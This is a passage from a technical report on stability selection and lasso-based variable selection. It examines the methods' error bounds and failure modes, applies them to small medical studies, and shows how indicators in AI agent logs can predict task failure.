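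The penalty λ explains the 4/3. The lasso increases a real predictor's coefficient until a further increase would improve the fit at a rate of exactly λ, the penalty per unit of coefficient. If x₁ and x₂ have both reached that point, x₃ would improve the fit at a rate of ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4/3 λ. That is more than λ, so x₃ enters as well. This holds for any penalty and any number of observations, so neither more data nor a better choice of λ solves the problem.

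A single real predictor cannot cause this failure unless a null duplicates it perfectly. With s real predictors, the condition is guaranteed to hold if all correlations between candidates are below 1/(2s − 1) in absolute value. For six real predictors that limit is 0.09, and the recorded features of AI runs are unlikely to all stay below it. The condition can also hold with larger correlations, so Zhao and Yu checked how often it held in random correlation matrices. With 32 candidates, it held in 83% of the matrices when four predictors were real and in 22% when eight were. With 256 candidates, 64 of them real, it never held. Even if the condition holds, a total close to 1 makes the correct model hard to select, as *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) notes.

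The lasso may still find all the real predictors when the condition fails. For this reason, *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) suggests using it as a filter, although some irrelevant predictors will also get through.

### How often stability selection picks such nulls

Nouraie and colleagues simulated a dataset with 100 observations and 1,000 candidates. Five candidates were real predictors, one strong and four weak. Ten nulls were correlated with all five, so that the total in the irrepresentable condition was 1.153. Over 100 half-samples, the lasso selected these ten nulls 47% of the time on average, and the four weak predictors 56% of the time. A threshold low enough to admit the weak predictors would probably also admit several of the nulls.

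They also checked the error bound in 240 settings of a similar design, and the average number of false positives exceeded it in 21. In one of these, with 200 observations, q = 5 and τ = 0.6, the bound was 0.13 and the average was 0.37. A single correlated null predictor caused nearly all of the excess. Its selection probability was 0.61, so it was selected in both halves of a pair with probability 0.61², or 0.37. The formula for the bound assumes exchangeable nulls, each with a selection probability of about 0.005.

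### Adding noise to the predictors

Their remedy, two-dimensional stability selection, adds random noise to every predictor value in a half-sample before fitting the lasso. It repeats this at several noise levels and averages the selection frequencies, so a candidate scores well only if the lasso keeps selecting it across half-samples and noise levels. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cut the average frequency of the correlated nulls from 47% to 9%. The weak real predictors stayed between 54% and 62% up to a noise level of 0.4 but fell to 29% at 0.75.

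Noise in a predictor affects the model's output in proportion to its coefficient, so large coefficients become costly. On average, noise with standard deviation δ adds (δ²/2)Σβⱼ² to the quantity that the lasso minimises. This is the extra penalty of the elastic net. If the real predictors are uncorrelated, the total in the irrepresentable condition changes from A to

$$\frac{A+\delta^2\,B/\lambda}{1+\delta^2}$$

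where B is the covariance between the null predictor and the outcome. In the example, A is 1.153 and B/λ is about −0.3, so the total drops below 1 once δ passes 0.34. B is slightly negative because the nulls are positively correlated with the four weak predictors and negatively with the strong one, and these associations nearly cancel.

The formula also shows a serious limit to what noise can do. It is a weighted average of A and B/λ, so when A is above 1, noise can help only if B is smaller than λ, meaning that the null's own association with the outcome is too weak for the lasso to select it first. In Zhao and Yu's example, x₃ has a stronger association with the outcome than either real predictor, so no amount of noise can make the condition hold at a penalty small enough to admit x₁ or x₂. The time-limit indicator is in much the same position. Noise is therefore unlikely to exclude a null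 that appears in most of the failures, which is the kind of null a screen needs to exclude.

Nouraie and colleagues then tested whether the randomness was necessary. They ran stability selection with a plain elastic net and no added noise, using 1,000 candidates, five real predictors and one correlated null. The table gives results over 200 simulated data sets.

| Method | Selected the correlated null, 200 observations | Same, 400 observations | Found exactly the five real predictors, 200 observations | Same, 400 observations |
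|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability selection with the lasso | 69.5% | 73% | 21% | 26.5% |
| Two-dimensional version | 1.5% | 5% | 4.5% | 68% |
| Stability selection with the elastic net | 0.5% | 2% | 18% | 79.5% |

The elastic net excluded the null about as well and recovered the correct set more often. The difference in recovery was larger with five correlated nulls and 400 observations, at 78% of data sets against 8.5%. Nouraie and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the extra penalty rather than the randomness, though they compared the methods in only one design. With 100 observations, no method found the correct set in more than 1.5% of data sets.

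Noise can also make selection less accurate. In one of their examples, two real predictors have a correlation of 0.5, and the total starts at 4/3 and rises towards 38 as noise increases. A single lasso fit without noise found the correct set in 34 to 45% of data sets. With 2,000 or more observations, even the best noise level reduced this to almost zero. Noise also reduced correct selections in a design where the condition already held. When the real predictors differed greatly in strength, the method often selected only the two strongest of five, partly because it places its threshold at the largest gap in the frequencies.

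Other remedies first rank the candidates. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) uses the ranking to give each candidate its own penalty weight. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) removes correlations between candidates in ranked order, and its guarantee holds only if each real predictor ranks above the irrelevant candidates correlated with it. With a dozen failures, ranking the candidates correctly may be as hard as selecting the real predictors.

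### Grouping duplicates

Grouping is a simpler remedy for near-duplicates. Faletto and Bien put similar candidates into groups and count a group as selected whenever the lasso picks at least one member. A group containing the two records of a loop would then have a selection frequency near 100%, even if each record's own frequency were only 50%.

They proved that the assumption-free bound still holds when groups replace individual candidates. If the 300 indicators form 200 groups and each half-sample selects ten groups on average, the bound at τ = 0.9 is 100/(0.8 × 200) = 0.63, compared with 0.42 for ungrouped indicators. To read this as a limit on null groups, we must again assume exchangeability, which is less plausible when groups differ in size. For example, if ten null indicators each have a selection probability of 1/30, a group containing all ten could have a selection probability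 as high as 1/3.

Groups based on correlation can also mislead. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that selection frequencies for groups may be inaccurate if the grouping is wrong or the predictors overlap in more complicated ways than simple correlation. The time-limit indicator has a correlation of about 0.57 with each of the two real predictors, crashes and repeated commands, which are almost uncorrelated with each other. Grouping at a cut-off of 0.9 leaves the indicator as a separate false lead, while a cut-off of 0.5 could merge crashes and repeated commands, although they are different problems.

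Grouping indicators by what they record, before looking at the failures, would be safer. Keeping one indicator per group also works if it is chosen without using the outcome. Faletto and Bien describe a method, the protolasso, that instead keeps the indicator in each group most correlated with the outcome. Making that choice on the full record before stability selection would invalidate the error bound.

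### What a selection frequency means

Shah and Samworth treat a candidate's selection frequency as an estimate of its selection probability. This differs from the probability that the candidate is real, which also depends on how many of the candidates are real. If all 300 indicators are null, even one selected 90% of the time is a false lead. The frequency also depends on q, the number of picks allowed, and increasing q raises the frequency without adding evidence.

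The frequency can also be a poor estimate of the selection probability. A candidate with a selection probability of one half may have almost any frequency in a single record, by the same rough calculation as for the two copies.

A selection frequency of 90% does not imply a 10% error rate. If each half-sample selects q = 10 predictors and only six predictors are real, at least four of the ten must be nulls. Nulls therefore account for at least 40% of the sum of all selection frequencies, however stable the results look.

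Averaging over analyses that each control the false discovery rate does not necessarily fix this. Ramdas gives a counterexample with 20 analyses of the same data and three candidates, one real and two null. Every analysis selects the real predictor, and in each study one analysis, chosen at random, also selects both nulls. Any given analysis does this in one study out of 20, and two of its three selections are then false, so its false discovery rate is (1/20) × (2/3), or 3.3%. But the selection frequencies in every study are 100%, 5% and 5%, so the nulls' share of the total is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. The share is higher because the analysis that makes the errors also selects the most predictors, which gives it too much weight in the average.

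### The stable false discovery rate

Ramdas proposes giving each candidate an allocation between 0 and 1, which could represent its share of the follow-up effort. The stable false discovery rate is the average of the nulls' total allocation divided by the total allocation to all candidates (or by 1, if that total is smaller). A simple procedure controls it:

1. Plan B analyses of the same data, each with a method that controls the false discovery rate at level α.
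2. In each analysis, give every selected candidate a score of 1 divided by the number selected, and every other candidate a score of 0.
3. Average each candidate's scores over the B analyses.
4. If every analysis selected something, divide all the averages by the largest one, so that the top candidate receives 1.

The stable false discovery rate of the result equals the average false discovery rate of the separate analyses, even though they use the same data. In the counterexample, each null receives about 0.017 instead of 0.05, and the nulls' share of the total falls to 3.3%.

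The guarantee limits the average share of effort wasted on null predictors if a team divides its effort in proportion to all the allocations. It doesn't cover a shortlist of predictors whose allocations exceed some cutoff.

Raw selection frequencies already have this property when every analysis selects the same number of candidates, as in stability selection with a fixed q. The property doesn't protect against false discoveries there, because a single lasso fit does not control the false discovery rate.

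Ramdas applied the procedure to data on 7,129 gene measurements from 38 leukaemia patients, 27 with one form of the disease and 11 with another. The 120 analyses differed in which of two ways they handled weak measurements, which of two statistical tests they used, and whether they included a random 80%, a random 90% or all of each patient group. All used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%. Each analysis selected between 178 and 951 measurements. Every analysis selected the same 66, while 4,655 were never selected.

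A separate cohort of 34 patients served as a check. A measurement counted as supported if the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also selected it there, with a difference in the same direction. Among measurements with allocations up to 0.25, 5.5% were supported, compared with 51.3% of those above 0.75, so larger allocations were a useful guide to which findings would recur. However, almost half of the top group lacked support, and the second cohort was too small to show whether those findings were false. Allocations improved only slightly on raw frequencies, with supported measurements receiving 32.9% of the total allocation and 31.3% of the total raw frequency.

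### Choices that void the bound

The proof of the original bound requires the two halves of a pair to give independent results. Nouraie and colleagues explain that the base selector may therefore use only the half-sample it is given, with settings fixed beforehand or computed from that half-sample alone. Several common practices break this rule.

Some analyses use bootstrap samples instead of complementary halves, drawing 400 runs from the 400 with replacement. Two such samples share many runs, which breaks the squaring step in the proof. Shah and Samworth found that bootstrapping gives very similar selection frequencies, but most of their theory does not cover it. The difference can matter for rare indicators. A bootstrap sample contains any given run about 63% of the time, so an indicator present in a single failed run could pass a 60% threshold. Complementary halves cap its frequency at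 50%.

Screening the candidates on the full record first does more damage. Suppose all 300 indicators are null and a team keeps the 20 that differ most between failures and successes. With q = 10, those 20 will have an average selection frequency of 50%, compared with 3% across all 300 without screening. The formula still gives a bound of 0.42 with p = 300, but that bound is now meaningless. Using p = 20 gives 6.25, which is also invalid because the screening used the failures in both halves. A team can instead screen by a rule that ignores the outcome, or repeat the screening within each half-sample so that it becomes part of the base selector.

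Tuning the penalty by cross-validation on all runs also passes information between the halves. The harm is probably smaller, since only the penalty depends on all the runs, but the theorem does not cover this case. Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of gene data from 120 rats has this flaw. Fixing q in advance avoids the problem.

Finally, an analyst may choose the threshold τ after seeing the selection frequencies. If the analyst set a minimum threshold beforehand, the bound for that minimum still holds, because raising the threshold never adds indicators to the list. With p = 300, q = 10 and a minimum of 0.6, the analyst must report a bound of 1.67, even if the final threshold is 0.9. Changing the random seed or the definition of failure until a favourite indicator passes has no such simple correction.

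## What did these methods find in small medical cohorts?

Medical researchers often have the same problem as the team with 12 failures: few patients with the outcome and many measurements on each. Their studies show how the methods perform on real records, where nobody knows which measurements are unrelated to the outcome. The best available check is therefore whether a selected predictor also predicts the outcome in new patients, but most of the studies below had no new patients to test.

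### How much the threshold matters

Hédou and colleagues applied Stabl, which uses artificial candidates to set its own threshold, to five clinical data sets. It reduced the number of features from between 1,400 and 35,000 to between 4 and 34.

The smallest cohort had 49 pregnant women, 29 of whom developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. A split of 29 to 20 gives about the same precision as 12 failures among 400 runs, by the rough measure used earlier. Stabl with the lasso selected nine of the 37,184 RNA measurements. In cross-validation, it kept fewer than a twentieth as many features as the lasso alone and predicted about as well.

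The second data set had 1,463 blood proteins from 68 patients with COVID-19, 25 of them severely ill. Hédou and colleagues also ran ordinary stability selection on these data at fixed thresholds. At 30%, the selected proteins gave an AUC of 0.85. At 50%, no protein passed, and the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. Raising the threshold from 30% to 50% on the pre-eclampsia data made the list about a fifth as long but lowered the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.78.

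The original error bound covers only thresholds above 50%, so an analyst who insisted on it would have had nothing to report from the COVID-19 data, although the proteins clearly carried information about severity.

The third data set had 6,348 features of three types, measured in 150 blood samples from 53 women. The outcome was the time until labour began. Stabl set a separate threshold for each type: 71% for proteins, 48% for immune-cell features and 37% for metabolites (small molecules such as hormones). It selected 7 proteins, 10 immune-cell features and 10 metabolites. By Stabl's estimate, a common threshold of 50% would have been too lenient for the proteins and too strict for the other two types.

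The other two data sets concerned preterm birth and infection after surgery. For preterm birth, Hédou and colleagues used 1,569 samples of vaginal bacteria from 580 women, 244 of whom delivered early. The signal was weak, and the 20 best models in an open competition on this problem had reached AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.69. Stabl matched the accuracy of the lasso with fewer features. The infection data came from a new study that followed 274 patients through bowel surgery and analysed a matched subset of 93, some of whom developed a surgical site infection. Stabl selected 25 of 1,846 features of blood taken before the operation, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.90). Stabl selected features anew in each round of cross-validation, so this AUC measures how well the procedure predicts and is only indirect evidence for those 25 features.

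### An error target with eight cases

Stabl has no target for the analyst to set in advance, but Ha, Müller-Nurasyid and colleagues (2023) set one in *Proteomics biomarker discovery for individualized prevention of familial pancreatic cancer*. They measured 330 blood proteins in 83 people from families prone to pancreatic cancer. Scans had found no lesions in 26 people and lesions in 49. The remaining eight had lesions that pathologists classed as true precursors of cancer after examining tissue removed in surgery. The researchers compared each pair of groups separately, so two of the three comparisons had only eight cases on one side, or about four in a typical half-sample.

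Their base selector was boosting, in a linear version and a flexible version that also allows curved effects. They used 50 complementary pairs. The linear version had q = 10 and a target of two false positives. The flexible version had twice as many terms to choose from, with q = 20 and a target of four. Under the unimodal assumption, the threshold was 0.55 for both. Without that assumption, the bounds at 0.55 would be about three false positives for the linear version and six for the flexible one.

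Five proteins passed in at least one comparison: FGF-BP1, PCSK9, PLA2G7, LYPD3 and MSLN. The flexible version selected all five, but its target allowed four false positives in each of three comparisons, or twelve in total, so all five could be false without violating the guarantee. The bound usually overstates the number of errors, so the real number is probably much smaller, but these data don't show by how much. The adaptive lasso, a version of the lasso that gives each candidate its own penalty, selected a very similar set of proteins. This is some evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of base selector, although every method used the same eight cases.

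The estimated effects are fragile. Ha and colleagues compared the eight cases with the people without lesions and estimated that a doubling of FGF-BP1 multiplies the odds of a precursor lesion by 43, with a 90% interval from 9 to 163. They made this estimate using the same people they had used to select the protein, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The cross-validated AUC exceeded 0.9 in both comparisons that involved the eight cases, but each test fold included only two of those cases.

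Before analysing the patients, Ha and colleagues had tried the approach on simulated data. They began with 30 observations, about six of them with the rarer outcome, and 500 candidates, ten of them real. Boosting predicted slightly better than the adaptive lasso and kept a larger share of real predictors. They then ran stability selection with 30 to 100 observations and 100 to 5,000 candidates, generating 100 data sets for each setting. (They used a threshold of 0.504 for a target of four false positives, although the unimodal formula requires 0.555 at their standard settings.)

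When the procedure selected any predictors, most of them were real. But it missed nearly half of the real predictors even with 100 observations, and with 5,000 candidates it often selected none. These simulations were also easier than a real screen in that every null predictor was independent of the outcome and of all the other candidates, which makes the nulls exchangeable by construction. The time-limit indicator in the invented evaluation, by contrast, is a null that overlaps with several real predictors.

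### Bootstrap frequencies from 11 events

*Beyond binary* (Velusamy, Dange and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in size to a very small failure record. At a hospital in Bengaluru, Velusamy and colleagues studied 100 patients who had had their mouth cancer completely removed. The cancer had invaded nerves in 34 of them. Pathologists normally record only whether nerve invasion is present, and Velusamy and colleagues asked whether details such as the size of the nerve help to predict patients' outcomes. Of the 34 patients, 30 had complete measurements, and 11 of those 30 had a recurrence or died during follow-up.

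They gave the lasso eight yes/no candidates, which makes 1.4 events per variable. Five-fold cross-validation chose a penalty so large that every coefficient was zero. They had expected this kind of problem and planned to rank the candidates by how often the lasso selected them in 500 bootstrap samples, calling a candidate stable if it was selected in at least 50% of them. They also repeated the analysis for a narrower outcome, the return of the cancer in the mouth or neck.

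| Candidate | Selected, any return or death | Selected, return in mouth or neck |
|---|---|---|
| Largest invaded nerve wider than 429 µm | 64.8% | 34.9% |
| Cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels | 55.0% | 38.3% |
| Most scattered pattern of growth | 53.2% | 30.4% |
| More than one nerve invaded | 49.8% | 17.1% |
| Dividing cancer cells inside a nerve | 44.8% | 30.4% |
| Invaded nerves outside the tumour | 29.0% | 16.7% |
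| Advanced tumour stage | 26.8% | 13.3% |
| Tumour deeper than 10 mm | 26.2% | 17.9% |

Three candidates passed for the first outcome and none for the second. The fourth missed by one bootstrap sample, with 249 out of 500.

Velusamy and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that 11 events are too few for reliable selection. They made no correction for testing several features. They also call for validation at other hospitals before anyone uses the results in treatment. They still conclude that nerve diameter is the strongest individual predictor, which is a fair description of these 30 patients but may not hold for others.

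The frequencies show that nerve diameter's lead does not depend on one or two patients, because it survives a good deal of reshuffling. That is a reason to measure nerve diameter in the next cohort, but the frequencies are much weaker evidence that the association is real. Those in the first column add up to 350%, so the lasso picked 3.5 of the eight candidates on average. Picking that many at random would give each candidate a frequency of 44%, only slightly below a cut-off of 50%.

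Bootstrap samples overlap, so the original error bound does not apply to them. The bound would not have been useful here anyway, because with q = 3.5 and eight candidates it is about five false positives at a threshold of 65%, and 1.5 even at a threshold of 100%.

Velusamy and colleagues chose the 429 µm cut-off in the full cohort, before drawing the bootstrap samples, because it best separated patients with and without events. They chose the cut-offs for the number of nerves and for dividing cells in the same way. These three candidates therefore had an advantage over candidates with conventional cut-offs, such as tumour depth, and resampling cannot reveal that advantage. Velusamy and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs chosen from the data produce false positives and inflated effects in small samples.

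The published tables imply that eight of the 30 patients had a large invaded nerve, the leading candidate, and that six of these eight had an event, compared with five of the other 22. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the length of follow-up, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015 and a two-sided p-value of 0.028. Both exceed the Bonferroni limit of 0.006 for eight candidates, which doesn't account for the choice of cut-off.

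Selection frequency also ignores the direction of an association. The scattered growth pattern, a known sign of aggressive cancer, passed the cutoff with a selection frequency of 53%. But in a model with nerve diameter and vessel invasion, it was associated with fewer events, although the estimate was too uncertain to mean much. Anyone who read only the frequencies would take the pattern for a stable warning sign.

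Velusamy and colleagues' final risk score adds up only nerve features. It leaves out vessel invasion and growth pattern, two of the three stable candidates, and can give double weight to invaded nerves outside the tumour, which had a frequency of 29%. The score had a concordance index of 0.68 in the same patients. After a bootstrap correction for overfitting, they report 0.32, which would make the score worse than guessing. But 0.32 is almost exactly 1 − 0.682, the value software returns if it is set up as though higher scores predict longer survival. The corrected figure may therefore have been calculated in the wrong direction, in which case the study has no usable estimate of how the score would perform in other patients.

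Nima, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used even fewer observations in *Experimental evolution and functional genetics identify KIC1 as a determinant*. They studied why some malaria parasites in Bangladesh survive artemisinin, the main drug against the disease. They fitted two elastic net models to seven variants in or near one parasite gene, *kic1*. One model used 15 isolates (parasite samples from different patients) and predicted how long each patient took to clear half of the parasites. The other used 20 isolates and predicted what share of the parasites survived the drug in a laboratory test.

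They counted a variant as robustly selected if it appeared in at least 80% of 1,000 bootstrap samples, and no variant met that threshold. The highest frequency was 77%, for a variant that the laboratory model kept and the patient model dropped. Three variants appeared in both models at 65 or 66%. Each final model kept four of the seven variants, and picking four of seven at random would give every variant a frequency of 57%.

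### Did selection frequency predict success on new data?

Neither study tested the pancreatic proteins or the oral cancer features on new patients. *Serum PCSK9 is a novel serological biomarker for the diagnosis and prognosis of pancreatic cancer* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined one of the five proteins, PCSK9. It found less PCSK9 in the blood of patients with pancreatic cancer than in healthy people, but more than in people with benign disease. Ha and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the families they studied. People with ordinary lesions had more PCSK9 than people without lesions, and people with precursor lesions had less than those with ordinary ones. Established cancer is a different condition from an early lesion, though, so the 2024 results neither confirm nor refute those of Ha and colleagues.

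Two of the five Stabl data sets had separate test groups. Hédou and colleagues tested the final COVID-19 model on 784 samples from 306 other patients, and the labour model on 27 samples from ten other women. In both groups, Stabl's shorter list predicted about as well as the lasso's longer one. However, these tests evaluate each list as a whole, and a list can predict well even if some of its entries are false.

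The malaria study went further and intervened. Nima and colleagues had exposed three cultures of a single isolate to rising doses of the drug over 18 months. All three became more resistant, and each acquired a different mutation in *kic1*. When the researchers then disrupted the gene in the original parasite, the share surviving the drug rose from 0.7% to between 9 and 11%. This is far stronger evidence than any selection frequency, but it isn't a success for the screen. The laboratory work had singled out the gene before anyone fitted the elastic net to the patients' isolates, and disrupting a gene does not test the seven natural variants. The variant with the 77% frequency even went with lower survival, the reverse of what disruption caused. (Other researchers had disrupted *kic1* in a standard laboratory strain without producing resistance, so the effect seems to depend on the parasite's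 other genes.)

Only one of the studies allows a predictor-by-predictor comparison. Alrumaihi (2026), in *Cross-Platform External Validation of a Locked 12-Gene Prognostic Panel in Lung Adenocarcinoma*, started from 504 patients with a common form of lung cancer, 182 of whom had died. Alrumaihi ranked 1,232 candidate genes by their association with survival, passed the top 250 to an elastic net, and refitted it on 200 bootstrap samples. The 12 genes selected most often became the panel. Alrumaihi had fixed the panel's size beforehand, along with a standard that each gene should be selected in at least 60% of the samples, but only six of the 12 met that standard.

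The ranking step used the outcomes of all 504 patients, which can inflate the frequencies. Alrumaihi measured this effect by repeating the ranking inside every bootstrap sample. The frequencies of the 12 panel genes fell by 4 to 20 percentage points. Only three still reached 60%, but ten would still have made the panel.

Alrumaihi then locked the panel and tested it in three outside cohorts with 1,066 patients and 384 deaths. The table gives concordance indices, where 0.5 is chance, for patients with a recorded cancer stage. Its last column compares the panel with 1,000 random 12-gene panels drawn from the same 1,232 genes.

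| Outside cohort | Deaths | Panel | Stage alone | Both | Random panels at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US cancer centre | 111 of 393 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.663 | 27% |
| Four centres | 235 of 439 | 0.578 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 30% |
| Japan, early-stage only | 35 of 226 | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 10% |

The panel gave some information about survival in every cohort, but it never predicted survival better than cancer stage, which doctors already know. Adding the panel to stage raised the index in two cohorts, by amounts that chance could explain. The random panels are a stricter comparison because many genes reflect the broad patterns of gene activity related to survival in this cancer, so a panel can predict fairly well even if its genes aren't special.

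For each gene, Alrumaihi also checked whether its association with survival had the same direction in the outside cohorts as in the original patients.

| Gene | Selection frequency | Outside cohorts with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| *FAIM2* | 78.5% | 2 of 3 |
| *NTSR1* | 72.5% | 2 of 3 |
| *CPS1* | 71.0% | 3 of 3 |
| *KRT81* | 63.0% | 3 of 3 |
| *IGFBP1* | 62.5% | 3 of 3 |
| *FLNC* | 60.0% | 2 of 3 |
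| *CIDEC* | 56.0% | 1 of 3 |
| *FBN2* | 54.0% | 2 of 3 |
| *CTNND2* | 54.0% | 3 of 3 |
| *CCL20* | 51.5% | 3 of 3 |
| *TFAP2A* | 48.5% | 3 of 3 |
| *MAGEA8* | 42.0% | 3 of 3 |

The six genes that met the 60% standard matched in 15 of 18 comparisons, as did the six that missed it. Guessing would give about nine matches for each group, so the panel as a whole did transfer, but in Alrumaihi's data a gene's frequency did not help predict whether it would transfer.

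A match in direction is a crude test because tiny and large associations count equally. When only associations whose 95% interval excluded no effect were counted, the more frequently selected genes had seven successes out of 18 and the others had five. This slightly favours the more frequently selected genes, but *FAIM2*, the most frequently selected, had no successes. A panel of only the six genes that met the 60% standard did about as well as the full panel in the first two cohorts, but its concordance index was 0.10 lower in the Japanese cohort.

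Alrumaihi's explanation is that frequency mostly reflects competition between correlated genes, which split the selections as near-duplicate indicators do.

Selection frequency was a better guide in Ramdas's leukaemia data, where the most frequently selected measurements held up in a second cohort far more often than the rest. The two results are compatible because Ramdas compared measurements that nearly every analysis had selected with others that few had, whereas the lung panel contains only the top 12 of 250 genes, with frequencies between 42% and 79%. On this evidence, frequency can help to discard candidates that a method hardly ever selects, but it is a poor guide to which of the remaining ones to trust.

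## Which recorded indicators have predicted failure in AI evaluations?

AI agents work through a task in many steps by calling tools, and evaluations of them produce far more failures than a small medical cohort does. One public collection of coding runs contains more than 66,000 failures. Tool errors, repetition and run length often accompany failure in such records. It is harder to tell whether an indicator is an early sign that a particular run is going wrong, a sign that most runs fail the task, or just a record of the failure itself.

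### What the logs contain

A log records a run's messages, commands and tool outputs in order. Researchers have used such logs to derive several kinds of indicator, which become available at different times.

| Indicator | Example | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Task and model | Text of the task, name of the model | Before the run |
| Tool errors | Share of edit commands that return an error | During the run |
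| Repetition | How often the run returns to the same type of step | During the run |
| Order of steps | How unusual each step is, given the one before | During the run |
| Text markers | Words in the messages, length of the messages | During the run |
| Internal activations | Numbers inside the model at a given step | During the run, if the team can run the model itself |
| Run length | Total number of steps | At the end |
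| Final action | Whether the agent submits a solution | At the end |

An indicator recorded only at the end of a run cannot give a warning, and it may be part of the failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in GUI-Odyssey, a set of 7,735 phone-navigation runs, 249 of which failed. Each run ends in a step labelled COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, and the same labels define success and failure. A model can therefore separate the outcomes perfectly, with an AUC of 1, so Cho and colleagues left these runs out of their tests of failure prediction. Stability selection would not solve this problem, because it would probably select the final label in every half-sample. That selection would not count as a false positive under the method's error bound, since the association is real.

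Run length can also leak into indicators that seem to use only the early part of a run. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor that read the first quarter of each run, and it had an AUC of 0.63. When it instead read a fixed number of steps, covering about as much of the run, the AUC was 0.57. Finding where the first quarter ends requires knowing the run's final length, so the first predictor had indirect access to that length, which had an AUC of 0.61 by itself.

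### State machines and the lasso

Cho and colleagues summarise runs with a state machine. They label each step by type, such as searching, editing or executing code, and each type is a state. The machine records which states follow which, and how often. Across twelve public data sets, the machines had 7 to 43 states.

For each run, they then compute how often it visits each state, along with how long the messages are and how often errors occur in that state. They also measure how unusual the order of steps is, using the average surprise over the run as one indicator. A step that follows the previous one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

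They used nine data sets to predict failure. The lasso, at one fixed penalty, chose indicators from a random 80% of the runs, and gradient boosting made the final predictions, which they tested on the other 20%. These are the results for five of the data sets:

| Data set | Runs | Failures | AUC on the other 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 8,337 | About 7,220 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety of agent behaviour) | 1,000 | About 500 | 0.894 |
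| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 5,000 | 3,180 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 1,666 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 123 | 0.703 |

The other four had between 800 and 2,166 runs each and gave AUCs from 0.774 to 0.941. The highest was for customer service tasks at a telephone company.

In the SWE-agent data, submitting a solution had the largest lasso weight and was associated with success. The next-largest weights linked failure to long edit messages, fewer types of step, less varied early behaviour, and editing errors. In the SWE-smith data, failure was associated with long tool outputs, long edit commands, editing errors, and erratic behaviour in the second half of the run.

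Editing errors appear on both lists and are a plausible warning sign. Not submitting a solution is closer to a description of failure than a warning sign, although many failed runs submit one. Cho and colleagues sorted the SWE-agent failures into two groups, and 56% were in a group of short runs, nearly all of which had submitted a solution.

The lasso was fitted without a target for false positives, so its weights don't show how many of the selected indicators are null. Many of the indicators also overlap. Cho and colleagues found that 14 measures of a run's structure formed only five to eight groups of near-duplicates, the largest of which contained run length and measures that closely follow it.

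Whether repetition indicates failure depends on the task. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to an earlier state 55 times on average, compared with 25 times for successful ones. In WebArena, successful runs did so more often than failed ones, 9.9 times compared with 6.4, perhaps because finding something on a website requires exploration. Among SWE-agent runs above a certain level of repetition, 95.6% failed, but 83% of all SWE-agent runs failed, and the rule caught only 45% of the failures.

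### A score can find hard tasks and miss bad runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Imagine a predictor that ignores the runs altogether and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. With ten failures and ten successes, there are 100 ways to pair a failure with a success:

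| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

The AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so it is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. The predictor identifies the hard task but doesn't help predict which attempts at it will fail.

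In general, if a share w of the pairs comes from the same model attempting the same task, the overall AUC is

$$A_{\text{overall}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

In the example, w is 18%. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it never exceeded 0.07%, because each failure is compared with successes from hundreds or thousands of other tasks. In an additional set of customer service tasks, its maximum was 0.16%. At a weight of 0.07%, going from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks would raise the overall AUC by less than 0.0004. The overall AUC is therefore almost unaffected by how well an indicator can identify a bad run.

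The largest collection has 80,036 SWE-agent runs, 83% of which failed. The predictor used indicators such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools.

| Information used | Overall AUC | AUC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate for that model and task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

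Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But in a fixed group of runs that all reached ten steps, the AUC within tasks still rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten. The log seems to contain some information about the individual run, and more as the run goes on.

That information may be much weaker for capable models. In a second collection, with 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the AUC within tasks stayed at about 0.50 through 20 steps. In a third, with 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differ in ways other than capability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the link with capability as only an association. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that warning signs found in an old model's failures will work for its successor.

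They also rebuilt the state-machine predictor. On complete SWE-agent runs, its overall AUC was 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Cho and colleagues had reported. After one step, its AUC within tasks was 0.51, about chance. The original result therefore supports using the predictor across tasks, but it is poor evidence that the predictor can give early warning of failure.

### Weak models are another shared cause

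When a record covers several models, an indicator can also predict failure by revealing which model produced the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined 3,492 runs in which seven models each attempted 500 software issues once. Of the 994 failures, 448 were on the 64 issues that no model solved.

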